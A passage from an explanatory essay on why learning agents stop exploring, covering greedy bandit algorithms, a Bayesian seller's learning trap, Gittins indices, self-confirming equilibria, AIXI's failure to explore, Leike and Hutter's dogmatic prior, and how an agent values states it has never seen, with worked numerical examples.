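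The proof gives a lower bound on p of e^(−O(K/Γ²)), where Γ is now the gap between the decoy and the other models. This bound can be very small. With ten arms and a gap of 0.1, K/Γ² is 1,000, so the bound is e raised to some multiple of −1,000. The theorem therefore shows that the agent can get stuck forever, but not that this happens often.

In simple cases the chance can be much larger. Suppose an agent knows of no relation between two arms, tries each once, and then always pulls the one with the higher average reward so far. If the better arm gives no reward on its first pull and the other arm gives one, the agent never returns to the better arm, because its average stays at 0 and the other arm's average can never fall to 0. With true reward rates of 0.9 and 0.6, this happens in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% of cases.

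A version of the theorem also covers agents that observe more than their payoffs. A decoy then has to match everything the agent sees while it follows the decoy's recommendations. If the commuter hears accurate traffic reports about the bridge on the way to the tunnel, a false belief about the bridge has to match those reports too, which is much harder.

### Which problems have decoys

Knowing how the arms are related does not usually protect a greedy agent. Slivkins and colleagues examined several commonly assumed structures and found decoys for almost all possible true models in each. In one, the payoff is a weighted sum of an arm's features; in another, similar arms have similar payoffs, within a known limit; and in a third, the payoff is a polynomial function of a single number the agent chooses, such as a price.

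As an example of the weighted sum, suppose a gardener sets water and shade each to high (+1) or low (−1). The true payoff is 0.6 × water + 0.2 × shade, so setting both high is best and pays 0.8. But the gardener believes the payoff is 0.2 × water − 0.2 × shade, and so chooses high water and low shade, expecting 0.4. The actual payoff is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, as expected. The belief is wrong about both water and shade, but the two errors cancel for the combination the gardener uses.

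Greedy agents can do much better when conditions change from round to round. Suppose the water setting sometimes comes out as 0.9 instead of 1. With low shade, the true payoff is then 0.54 − 0.2 = 0.34, but the gardener expects 0.18 + 0.2 = 0.38. If water is at 1 and the shade setting comes out as −0.9, the true payoff is 0.42, but the gardener still expects 0.38. These variations separate the effect of water from the effect of shade, so the gardener's false belief no longer matches the observed payoffs.

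Slivkins and colleagues prove this for weighted sums in general. The problem has no decoy if each arm's features vary independently of the other arms' and in enough directions to reveal every weight. Very small variations are enough, although earlier work they cite gives weaker regret guarantees for smaller variations. The agent doesn't explore on purpose, but the variation gives it some of the information it would otherwise get by exploring.

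Changing conditions do not help if one arm has a feature that none of the others share. A commuter who drives familiar roads in different conditions can learn how rain and roadworks affect journey times, but not how reliable the ferry is, so a false belief about the ferry can persist however much they drive. Changing conditions also do not help if the agent knows only that similar arms in similar conditions have similar payoffs, because it can then learn very little about arms unlike those it has tried.

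The greedy rule deserves little credit for the cases in which it succeeds. When there is no decoy, any algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than time, provided it avoids arms that its data have already shown, with high confidence, to be suboptimal. Slivkins and colleagues conclude that these self-identifiable problems are easy.

### A seller who stops learning

The greedy agent in these proofs picks one model and acts as though it were true. A greedy agent that keeps probabilities for all its models and updates them by Bayes' rule can also get stuck. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) describes a seller who offers a product to one customer at a time and knows that demand follows one of two curves. At price p, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p on the steep curve and 0.8 − 0.3p on the shallow one. The best price is about 0.78 if the steep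 curve is true and 1.33 if the shallow one is. The curves cross at a price of 1, where the customer buys with probability 1/2 either way, so the customer's decision is no evidence about which curve is true.

Suppose the seller gives the shallow curve a probability of 2/3. Averaging the curves gives a probability of sale of 1 − 0.5p, and the price that maximises expected revenue from the next customer is exactly 1. A greedy seller charges this price and learns nothing, so it charges the same price to every later customer. It earns 0.5 per customer, when it could earn 0.544 on the steep curve or 0.533 on the shallow one.

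A seller that starts with even odds can drift into this position. Its first price is about 0.92. A refusal raises the probability of the shallow curve from 0.50 to 0.53, and a purchase lowers it to 0.48. As the probability approaches 2/3, the price approaches 1 and the seller learns less from each customer's decision. For these two curves, Bayes' rule implies that a refusal can never raise the probability past 2/3.

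The seller's probability for the shallow curve must therefore settle either at 0, where the seller is sure of the steep curve, or at 2/3, where it is stuck. A coherent agent expects its probability to stay the same on average, here at 1/2, so the chance x of ending at 2/3 must satisfy x × 2/3 = 1/2, which gives x = 3/4. A greedy seller thus gets stuck three times out of four, even with only two hypotheses, one of them true. It always gets stuck if the shallow curve is true, because Bayes' rule will not make it sure of the wrong curve, and half the time if the steep curve is true.

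Loertscher and McLennan (2012), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, call such situations learning traps and compare the mechanism to a ratchet. Near the uninformative action, the agent experiments so little that an observation can move its belief much closer to the stuck belief, but not much farther from it. The seller could charge slightly more or less than 1, but such small changes reveal little. At the stuck belief, charging 1.1 lowers expected revenue by only 0.005, but the probability of a sale at that price differs by only 0.06 between the two curves.

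A seller who values information can still settle on the wrong price for good. As Loertscher and McLennan recount, McLennan proved in 1984 that a seller who maximises discounted revenue over an infinite future can fail to learn which of two demand curves is true. The 2012 paper extends this to any number of hypotheses. These proofs apply when the discount factor is low enough, so they leave open what a very patient seller would do.

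### Optimal agents that stop experimenting

Patient agents can get stuck on the wrong action more easily when their options are separate, like slot machines, than when they can make small changes, as a seller can by changing a price by a penny. Loertscher and McLennan point out that each experiment with separate options may require giving up some minimum amount of immediate reward. An agent should stop experimenting when it expects to gain less than that from learning.

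In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild showed that a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices can settle on the wrong one for good. According to Harrison and colleagues, he found that following the optimal discounted policy does not, in general, guarantee that the seller learns what demand is like. Easley and Kiefer studied the question for more general sets of actions in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (1988), and proved that under general conditions the agent's beliefs settle down, though not always on the truth. The optimal policy leads to complete learning in some problems but not in others. Philippe Aghion, Patrick Bolton, Christopher Harris and Bruno Jullien also studied more general sets of actions in 1991.

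Similar results hold for bandit problems. *Bandit problems with infinitely many arms* reports a proof by Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram that whenever an optimal agent with a constant discount factor chooses an arm, it has a positive probability of choosing that arm forever. In *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, Brezzi and Lai (2000) studied a general bandit problem in which the Gittins index gives the optimal policy. They showed that discounting leads to incomplete learning, as Bose, Magdalinos and Makris (2021) explain in *Learning with endogenous information*.

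### The chance of abandoning a good machine

In the example of the two slot machines, if the agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and a flat prior, the unknown machine's Gittins index starts at about 0.70 and falls to about 0.50 after one failure. The agent therefore tries the unknown machine first, but goes back to the known one if that first pull fails.

We can check both decisions without computing the index. With a discount factor of 0.9, all the pulls after the next one are worth a total of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 times as much as a single pull now. The first trial lowers the expected payoff of the current pull by 0.1. Half the time it raises the estimate to 2/3, which is 0.067 above the known machine. Even if the agent learned nothing more after that, the expected gain from later pulls would be 0.5 × 0.067 × 9 = 0.3, so the trial is clearly worthwhile.

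After a failure, the estimate is 1/3 and another trial costs 0.267. To find the most that a trial could gain, suppose it revealed the machine's exact rate θ. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, uses this kind of assumption to find an upper limit for the index. The agent would then gain θ − 0.6 on every later pull if θ was above 0.6, and nothing otherwise. Its belief after one failure has density 2(1 − θ), so the average gain per pull would be

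∫ (θ − 0.6) × 2(1 − θ) dθ = 0.0213,

where the integral runs from 0.6 to 1. Multiplying by 9 gives 0.192. Even complete knowledge of the machine would be worth less than the 0.267 the trial costs.

The choice is permanent, because the agent faces the same decision in every later round. After the first pull, the agent therefore has a 10% chance of dropping a machine that pays 90% of the time and a 30% chance of dropping one that pays 70% of the time, although both are better than the known machine.

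The full probability is slightly higher, because the agent can also drop the 90% machine later. It continues after a failure only if it has seen enough successes to keep the index above 0.6. For each failure, the table gives the number of successes the agent needs and the chance that it drops the machine.

| Failure | Successes needed to continue | Chance of dropping the 90% machine |
|---|---|---|
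| First | 1 | 10% |
| Second | 2 | 0.90% |
| Third | 4 | 0.53% |
| Fourth | 5 | 0.06% |
| Fifth | 7 | 0.05% |

The second row, for example, covers one sequence, a success followed by two failures, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. Later failures add less than 0.03 percentage points, so the total is about 11.5%. The decision is closest after two successes and two failures, when the index is about 0.601 and the agent only just continues.

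The agent is most likely to abandon the 90% machine at the start, because it gives up after one failure if it has seen no successes, but tolerates several after a long run of them. Once it abandons that machine, its expected regret is 0.3 per pull. Averaged over all cases, including those in which the agent finds the better machine, the permanent loss is about 0.035 per pull.

A more patient agent makes this mistake less often. After n failures and no successes, the estimate is 1/(n + 2), so another trial costs 0.6 − 1/(n + 2). By the same reasoning as before, the gain is at most

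γ/(1 − γ) × 0.4^(n+2)/(n + 2).

As n grows, this limit shrinks towards zero while the loss from another trial rises towards 0.6. So for any discount factor below 1, the agent should stop after some number of failures in a row. With a discount factor of 0.99, it stops after three at the latest, because it would then give up 0.4 on another trial to gain at most 0.203. It therefore drops the 90% machine in at least one case in a thousand. With a discount factor of 0.999, it stops after five failures at the latest, which gives a chance of at least one in a hundred thousand. Moving the discount factor closer to 1 can make the chance of permanent error as small as we like, but the chance stays above zero for any factor below 1.

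### When an agent does learn the truth

An agent can guarantee that it learns by ruling out uninformative actions. Harrison and colleagues prove that a seller's beliefs converge on the true curve exponentially fast if it only sets prices at which the two curves' probabilities of a sale differ by more than some fixed amount. They also describe two modified greedy policies whose expected total loss, compared with a seller who knows the curve, stays below a constant however many customers arrive.

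An agent can also learn the truth if evidence arrives whatever it does. In the model studied by Bose and colleagues, a firm receives a series of opportunities to innovate and sees whether each is profitable before deciding whether to take it. The firm is unsure how its past innovations affect later opportunities, but because it sees every opportunity, including those it turns down, it keeps receiving evidence and eventually learns the truth. A gambler who could watch others play the unknown machine would be in a similar position.

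*Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data* (Easley and Kiefer, 1989) proved that there is always a nearly optimal policy under which the agent learns every parameter that its actions could reveal. In the slot machine example, suppose the agent drops the unknown machine but tries it again on every hundredth pull. Discounting at 0.9 per pull shrinks the loss from the first such trial by a factor of about 38,000, and the losses from later trials are far smaller. Together, the trials reduce the agent's total expected payoff of about 6 by less than 0.00002. The agent will eventually learn the machine's rate and can switch if it is better.

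Discounting also explains why the strictly optimal agent skips the late trials. It shrinks their benefits as well as the expected utility they sacrifice, and the agent calculates that the benefits are smaller. Easley and Kiefer found other nearly optimal policies with very different long-run results. Two agents can therefore come equally close to the maximum expected utility even if only one of them ever learns the truth.

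### Self-confirming equilibrium

Game theorists have studied the same problem in groups of agents. In 1993, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined a self-confirming equilibrium as a situation in which each player does what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything the player observes. The beliefs may be wrong about what would happen if the player acted differently. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each player's strategy is best against the others' actual strategies.

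For example, a shop owner may keep prices high because they think a rival would answer any cut with a price war, when in fact the rival would do nothing. The owner never cuts prices, so they never learn that the belief is wrong, and the two shops can stay in a self-confirming equilibrium indefinitely. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the owner would gain by cutting prices.

A local equilibrium is the case with one player and an environment that doesn't respond strategically. The agent that has dropped the 90% machine is wrong about that machine but right about the one it still uses. The stuck seller doesn't know which demand curve is true, but correctly believes that half of its customers will buy at a price of 1. Both agents have correct beliefs about everything they will see if they carry on as before.

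Economists often justify studying equilibria by assuming that people have had time to learn and adjust, as Loertscher and McLennan note. If learning can stop early, stable behaviour is weak evidence that people understand their situation. Fudenberg and Levine found that players who live long enough and are patient enough will experiment until their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium. As with the slot machines, how much the players learn depends on how much they care about the future.

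### Whether the agent has made a mistake

An observer who knows that the unknown machine pays 0.9 can see that the agent should go back to it. The agent does not know this, and its choice is correct given its prior and utility function. After one failure, it still assigns a probability of 0.16 to the unknown machine being better than the known one, but it stops because the expected loss from another trial exceeds the expected gain by at least 0.267 − 0.192 = 0.075.

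Before its first pull, the agent can calculate that there is an 8% chance that the unknown machine is better but will fail the first time, leading the agent to abandon it wrongly. Giving every machine a second chance would rescue some of these good machines, but the agent would also waste pulls on bad ones, which are more common among machines that have just failed. Under its prior, the agent would lose more on average than it gained.

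This defence depends on the prior. Suppose that 99% of unfamiliar machines pay out with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.1. An agent that knew this would still put the chance of a payout at 0.83 after a machine's first failure, so it would try again. The agent with the flat prior gives up, and being coherent does not correct this. It is fair to say that this agent has the wrong beliefs for such a world, although it has reasoned correctly from them. If its prior matches the machines it meets, it gives up on some good machines because it avoids spending too long on bad ones.

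The defence also depends on whose utility counts. Slivkins and colleagues describe an online platform where customers read earlier reviews and buy whatever looks best. Together they act like a single greedy agent, and a good product with a few unlucky early reviews may never get another buyer. No customer has made a mistake, since the information from trying a doubtful product would mostly benefit other people. But the customers as a group would do better if some tried it.

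## Proofs about agents that consider every computable world

An agent can settle on the wrong action because its prior gives too little probability to the truth. This can happen even if the prior gives some probability to every environment a computer program could simulate. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised Bayes-optimal agent, has such a prior, but it can still stop exploring too early, and with some versions of the prior it never explores at all.

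### AIXI and the universal prior

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is any rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. These probabilities can change at a fixed time, and an action can lower the reward a million steps later, so AIXI has to consider far more possibilities than a gambler choosing between two slot machines.

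Let V_ν^π(h) be the discounted reward the agent expects if it follows policy π in environment ν after history h. Dividing this by the sum of the discount weights gives a value between 0 and 1, so pulling the known slot machine for ever is worth 0.6. AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it averages over all of them:

V_ξ^π(h) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) V_ν^π(h).

Here w(ν | h) is the probability that Bayes' rule gives environment ν after the history h, and ξ is the weighted mixture of all the environments. AIXI follows the policy with the highest V_ξ^π. As with the slot machines, this value already includes the value of learning.

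The usual prior is w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates ν. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits gets about one in a million. Ray Solomonoff introduced this weighting in the 1960s for predicting sequences, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* extends it to agents that act. No computer can carry out the full calculation, so AIXI is a theoretical standard rather than a practical design.

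The length of a program depends on the programming language. A short translator can convert programs from one language to another, so changing the language lengthens each program by at most the translator's length. This makes the choice of language fairly unimportant for prediction, but it can still greatly affect AIXI.

### Why a predictor outgrows a poor prior

Suppose a predictor has to guess each bit of a sequence that some program generates. It assigns a weight to every possible program and always predicts the bit backed by more of the total weight. Whenever it is wrong, it discards the programs that predicted wrongly, which held at least half of the remaining weight. It never discards the true program. If that program started with a weight of one in a million, the predictor can make at most 19 mistakes, because a twentieth mistake would leave less total weight than the true program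 has. Starting at one in a trillion only raises the limit to 39.

A poor prior therefore causes a predictor to make only a limited number of mistakes. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, likewise notes that priors from different languages converge as data accumulate. This works because the predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so it eventually rules out every program that predicts wrongly.

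An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns the true value of its own policy, but generally not the value of actions it leaves untried. A false belief about an untried action can keep its full weight for ever, as the stuck commuter's belief about the bridge does.

### AIXI stops exploring

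Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) claimed that AIXI could eventually learn every relevant problem. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards for this. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, its value converges to the best value available from its current position. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if this holds on average over time, so it can keep making serious mistakes forever as long as they take up a shrinking share of its time.

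Hutter conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard in all computable environments. Orseau (2010) proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that it does not, and that no other choice of prior would help. Leike (2016) gives a short version of the proof in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*.

An environment could offer a safe action that gives a reward of 1/2 every time and an exploratory action that starts a long detour with no reward. The detours get longer over time. If the agent starts one at step t, at most a fraction 1/t of its discounted future remains when it gets back, so the value of starting it is at most 1/t.

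Suppose AIXI took such detours infinitely often. Since it learns the value of its own policy, the value it expects at the start of each detour would fall towards zero. But the true environment is deterministic and always matches what AIXI observes, so the probability AIXI assigns to it never drops below the prior. If that prior is 0.02, AIXI can always expect at least 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01 from taking the safe action for ever. It will not choose a detour that it expects to be worth less, so it must stop exploring at some point.

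A second environment is identical until AIXI has stopped exploring, after which the exploratory action always gives a reward of 1. Because AIXI no longer tries that action, it forever collects 1/2 per step when it could get 1. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a numerical example. A safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each possible starting step i, which is 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1 and 1/24 for step 2. Its discount factor is 0.9.

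Always taking the safe action is worth 0.5. If the agent instead tries the second action at step 0, and goes back to the safe one for good if it gets nothing, it expects

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875.

So a Bayes-optimal agent must explore early on. But suppose it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that this action will never pay is now 102/103. Even if the agent could be sure of getting 1 for ever in the remaining case, another trial would be worth at most

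102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 = 0.455,

where 0.45 is the value of the safe action after one lost turn. This is below 0.5, so the agent never tries again.

The agent can stop exploring much sooner than that. After a failure at step t, the chance that the second action will ever produce a reward is 1/(t + 3). Further trials cannot be worthwhile once this chance is below 1/11, so a single failure at step 9 or later ends exploration for good. If the action then starts producing rewards at step 500, the agent will not notice. Cohen and colleagues regard stopping as reasonable, given how dangerous it can be to explore everything.

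Orseau's theorem covers every prior, but it shows only that each agent fails in some environment, possibly one it has good reason to think unlikely. The standard is also very demanding. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no agent with a deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, at least when discounting is computable. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives none. An agent that comes to act optimally here must eventually stop making long runs of "down". It will then fail in a world where a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The weak standard is achievable for some kinds of discounting, including a constant discount factor, but only by agents with extra exploration built in.

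Bayes-optimal agents do much better in some restricted classes of environment. Leike describes a result of Hutter's about environments with finitely many states, where the agent can reach every state from any other. A Bayes-optimal agent becomes strongly asymptotically optimal in these environments if it looks further and further ahead over time, because the fixed number of steps needed to explore everything from scratch becomes a negligible part of the future it cares about. With a constant discount factor, the agent never looks further ahead than it did at the start, and it can get stuck even in these environments.

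### The dogmatic prior

Orseau's agent explores for a while and then stops. Leike and Hutter showed that a universal prior can also prevent an agent from exploring at all. They call this the dogmatic prior, because it makes the agent follow an arbitrary policy by leading it to expect a bad outcome if it deviates.

The construction starts with any computable policy π, such as "always pull the known machine", and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. Next comes a punishing environment, ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν gives every observation and reward the same probability as ξ does. From the agent's first deviation onwards, the reward is 0 for ever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The dogmatic mixture is

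ξ' = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment keeps some weight through the second term, so the prior is still universal. Relative to each other, the punishing environment has probability 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary mixture ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, these are about 0.990 and 0.010.

While the agent follows π, evidence cannot change these proportions. Bayes' rule gives the punishing environment the probability

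½ ν(h) / (½ ν(h) + (ε/2) ξ(h)),

where ν(h) and ξ(h) are the probabilities that each gives to the observations and rewards so far. The two are equal for any history in which the agent has followed π. They cancel, leaving 1/(1 + ε), exactly as at the start. The agent is still learning in other ways. It may become excellent at predicting what happens when it obeys, but those predictions are the same whether or not hell awaits it.

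Now compare the agent's options. If it obeys, ν and ξ agree about what will happen, so it can expect at least V_ξ^π(h), the value of π under the ordinary mixture. Suppose this is above ε. If the agent deviates, it gets 0 in the punishing environment and at most 1 otherwise, so the value of deviating is at most

1/(1 + ε) × 0 + ε/(1 + ε) × 1 = ε/(1 + ε) < ε.

Obeying is worth more than ε and deviating is worth less, so obeying is the only optimal action.

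With ε = 0.01 and the known machine paying 0.6, the agent compares 0.6 with at most 0.0099. It would refuse to try the unknown machine even if that machine paid every time, and even if the known machine paid only one time in fifty. The proof rules out any other choice unless the expected value of obeying falls to ε or below.

A much lower probability of hell could also keep the agent from switching machines. Suppose the agent would value switching at 0.9 if it ignored the possibility of hell. If it gives hell a probability p, switching is worth (1 − p) × 0.9, which is below 0.6 whenever p is above one third.

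Leike and Hutter also calculate how unusual the programming language for a dogmatic prior must be. The table gives an upper limit on the number of bits that the new language adds to ordinary programs.

| ε | Probability of the punishing environment | Most that deviating can be worth | Bits added to ordinary programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.0909 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.0010 | 10 |

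Seven extra bits would cost the sequence predictor at most seven more mistakes. They can keep AIXI from ever trying the unknown machine.

The same construction works for almost any task. Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π is a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior earns an average of 1/3 per step, less than the 1/2 it would get by guessing at random. An agent that cares only about the next reward does better. Once it has learned that π is about to give a wrong answer, it expects almost no reward from following π, so it has little to lose by deviating. A more patient agent keeps following π because it also counts the rewards from later correct answers.

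Leike and Hutter describe another bad prior for an agent with two possible actions and a fixed lifetime of m steps. In the programming language that defines this prior, every program begins with a key of m bits, and each bit determines whether the environment swaps the two actions at that step. All keys are equally likely, so the agent expects the same reward from every sequence of actions and has no reason to prefer exploratory ones.

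These proofs show that bad universal priors exist, not that they are common. Leike and Hutter call the languages behind them unnatural, and the language behind the dogmatic prior has to contain a description of the policy the agent keeps following. But nobody has satisfactorily defined what makes a language natural. A definition could require a short translator to some reference language, but someone would still have to choose the reference language. Markus Müller tried to rank languages by how easily they simulate one another, but the procedure has no stable solution. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because its performance depends on the choice of language.

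### A better prior or forced exploration

People who discussed the dogmatic prior online in 2015 disagreed about the remedy. Some argued for an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with a better prior. They thought that an agent with a good prior already explores as much as it should, and that forcing an agent with a bad prior to explore would not reliably fix it. Others wanted a learning phase, in which an operator overrides the agent's choices and makes it try many actions, or a minimum rate of exploration that applies whatever the prior.

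Forced exploration cures the simplest dogma. If an operator makes the agent pull the unknown machine once, the punishing environment gives no reward from then on, so the first payoff from either machine refutes it. An unlucky start can strengthen the agent's belief in that environment for a while. If the forced pull pays nothing, and the ordinary mixture gave it a 1/2 chance of paying, the odds in favour of the punishing environment double from 100:1 to 200:1.

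But a small change to the prior defeats any learning phase of fixed length. If the punishing environment behaves normally for the first million steps, whatever the agent does, and punishes deviations only after that, a learning phase of a million steps gives no evidence against it. For any one prior, a long enough phase would deal with threats of this kind, because the total weight of the environments that start punishing after step n shrinks towards zero as n grows. The required length depends on the prior, so the operator cannot choose it without knowing something about the prior's faults.

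Critics of the learning phase asked how anyone would know when the agent had explored enough. Leike's work contains a more precise version of this problem. A Bayesian agent that explores thoroughly for long enough can then switch to maximising reward and do almost as well as possible. But to choose when to switch, it would have to know how far its policy falls short of the best one, and that depends on the true environment, which it does not know.

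The critics also pointed to beliefs that no acceptable training could test. An agent might give high probability to a world exactly like ours except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. Forcing the agent to try other actions, for however long, gives it no evidence against this belief. This is a strong objection to relying on a learning phase alone, because the mistaken belief would make the agent explore too much after the phase ended.

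They made a similar argument against a minimum exploration rate. Suppose two theories of physics fit all the evidence so far, and an experiment could tell them apart but would destroy the universe if one of them is true. Whether to run it depends on how probable that theory is, so no single rate of exploration can be right for every prior. A supporter of a minimum rate replied that it might be easier to find a rate that works tolerably with most priors than to make sure that a prior leads to sensible exploration. That is plausible for a program learning a video game, which can start again after a fatal mistake, but much less plausible where a mistake can be final.

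The case for a better prior is also incomplete, because it doesn't explain how to find a prior that produces good exploration. Its defenders accepted that being universal is not enough and that they couldn't define the right prior. One agreed that a learning phase could be useful if someone found priors that reliably improve after a known amount of forced exploration, but knew of no such proposal. Others suspected that using an ordinary programming language, with nothing strange added, would avoid the dogmatic prior, but they had no proof.

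## What utility an agent can assign to states it has never seen

AIXI receives a reward with every observation, so it does not have to judge what a state is worth when it gets there. An agent whose utility function is about the world itself, like the mind that values tasty cheesecake, needs a utility for every state it might bring about, including those it has never seen. That utility partly determines whether the state is worth exploring.

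### Three kinds of ignorance

A commuter who has never taken the ferry may be uncertain about the world, because they don't know how long the crossing takes, or about value, because they know the timetable but not whether they would enjoy the trip. A commuter in 1950 was more deeply ignorant about working from home over the internet. Their picture of the world didn't include it, so they had neither a probability nor a utility for it.

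A commuter who has never taken the boat to work can have a prior over whether they will enjoy it, as well as over how long the crossing will take. If the trip has a utility of 0.9 for someone who enjoys it and 0.2 for someone who gets seasick, and the commuter thinks there is a 60% chance of enjoying it, its expected utility is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. That is slightly better than a familiar road with a utility of 0.6, even before counting the value of learning whether they enjoy the boat.

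The commuter of 1950 cannot do this calculation, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not help. The theorem starts from a given set of outcomes, and its axioms concern gambles among them. If someone adds an outcome to the set, the agent can give it a utility of −1,000 or 1,000 and still be coherent. The agent can determine the utility by comparing the new outcome with gambles among the old ones, but only if it can describe the new outcome. For example, if the best and worst old outcomes have utilities 1 and 0, and the agent finds the new outcome exactly as good as an even chance of those two, then the new outcome's utility is 0.5.

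### Choosing a default

A programmer could avoid the question by giving every unseen state the same default value. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 per step and the agent is in a room worth 0.6. It can walk into unseen rooms and back, and it always goes to the room with the highest assigned utility.

| Default for an unseen room | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Maximum (1) | Tries one room after another until it finds one worth 1 |
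| Minimum (0) | Stays where it is for good |
| Midpoint (0.5) | Stays, but would leave a room worth less than 0.5 |
| Average of the rooms seen so far | Stays in the best room it has seen |

The result in the last row is true whatever the rooms are worth, because an average is never higher than the largest of the numbers averaged.

The optimistic default makes even a greedy agent explore, and the R-max algorithm relies on this effect. But if there are a thousand other rooms, each worth 0.2, the agent loses 0.4 on each of a thousand visits before it settles in the first room. The example also assumes that the agent can always go back, which it can't do from an irreversible trap. The pessimistic default keeps the agent out of traps, but the agent would stay in a first room worth 0.01 just as it would in one worth 0.6.

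A default utility of zero for unseen states is not neutral, because the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary. Suppose the programmer subtracts 1 from the utility of every known room but still gives unseen rooms 0. The first room is then worth −0.4 and the maximum utility is 0, so an agent that used to stay put will explore everything. Any default is therefore optimistic or pessimistic relative to the known states, even if the programmer didn't intend it.

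Assigning the midpoint has the same fault as the greedy rule, although it seems the most reasonable choice. Suppose the new room is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, and one visit reveals it. The agent can then stay if the value is above 0.6 and go back if it is below, which gives it an average of 0.68 per step from then on. On average, it loses 0.1 on the visit and gains 0.08 on each later step, so with two or more later steps and no discounting, it should go.

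An agent that compares single numbers can still make the right choice if the default is the room's Gittins index. With discount factor γ, the index g of such a room satisfies

0.5 + γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + g²)/2 = g/(1 − γ).

The left side is the value of visiting the new room once and then staying in the better of that room and a room worth g. The right side is the value of staying in the room worth g from the start. The solution is about 0.59 for a discount factor of 0.5, 0.76 for 0.9 and 0.91 for 0.99, so the right default moves from the average towards the maximum as the agent becomes more patient. The amount above 0.5 is the learning component of the index.

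### Experiences unlike any before

All this assumes that the agent can assign probabilities to what an unfamiliar state would be worth. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, the philosopher L. A. Paul denies that people can do this for some of their most important decisions. Paul argues that people cannot rationally decide whether to have a child by projecting what it would be like for them, because they can learn that only by having one.

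The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Paul's later book, *Transformative Experience*, illustrates the argument with a person who could become a vampire. To know what being a vampire is worth to them, they would have to know what vampire experiences are like, and no human has had one. The experience might also change what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love as an example of an experience that both teaches people what it is like and changes what they want.

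Villiger (2024) notes that many philosophers have replied. *Expecting the Unexpected* objects that new experiences resemble familiar ones, and that the partial knowledge this gives is often enough to assign probabilities to how desirable they would be. For example, someone who has looked after a niece for a fortnight knows something about parenthood. Steele and Stefánsson make a similar point in *Beyond Uncertainty* about a film festival. People easily compare going to the festival with staying at home, even though part of its appeal is the chance of discovering a genre they have never heard of.

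These replies work well for festivals and fairly well for having children, but less well for becoming a vampire, where the agent has little to compare. An agent with a fixed utility function avoids half of the problem, because no experience changes what it values. It can also put a very wide prior on the value of being a vampire and choose accordingly. That choice will be coherent, but it will depend almost entirely on the prior's width and center.

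### Making room for what the agent cannot describe

Someone who considers becoming a vampire can name the possibility, but Steele and Stefánsson study agents who leave some possibilities out, either because they lack the concepts or because they weren't thinking of them. In their example, a tenant deciding whether to keep renting or buy has considered only whether the rent will rise. The tenant then realises that the owner might sell the flat, which adds a new possibility, and later that interest rates might change, which splits the existing possibilities into finer ones.

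A tenant who expects such surprises could add "none of the above" to the list from the start. Steele and Stefánsson object that the tenant cannot understand this entry if it means every other way the world might be, because it would include possibilities the tenant cannot grasp. One reply is that people often use vague propositions. A cyclist can allow for "some unusual road incident" without thinking of swooping magpies. Steele and Stefánsson accept this reply for a narrower entry, the "subjective catch-all", which covers only what the agent suspects it has left out.

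They argue that an agent can give the catch-all a probability and a utility based on experience. Their main example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policymaker might prefer the plan under every contingency they can describe, but reject it because the unforeseen effects of major new technologies have often been bad. The policymaker is still maximising expected utility, because the sum includes the catch-all.

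Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, show how a person's choices could reveal the utility they assign to unknown outcomes. In their example, two medicines treat the same condition. One is well tried, and the other is new but more effective in tests. Each can succeed, fail or do something nobody has thought of. A state specifies what both medicines would do, so there are nine states, and the patient can fully describe only the four in which each medicine either succeeds or fails.

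Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the old medicine succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise fails. The new one succeeds with probability 0.63, fails with probability 0.27 and has an unknown effect with probability 0.1. If u is the utility of the unknown effect, the new medicine is worth

0.63 × 1 + 0.27 × 0 + 0.1 × u.

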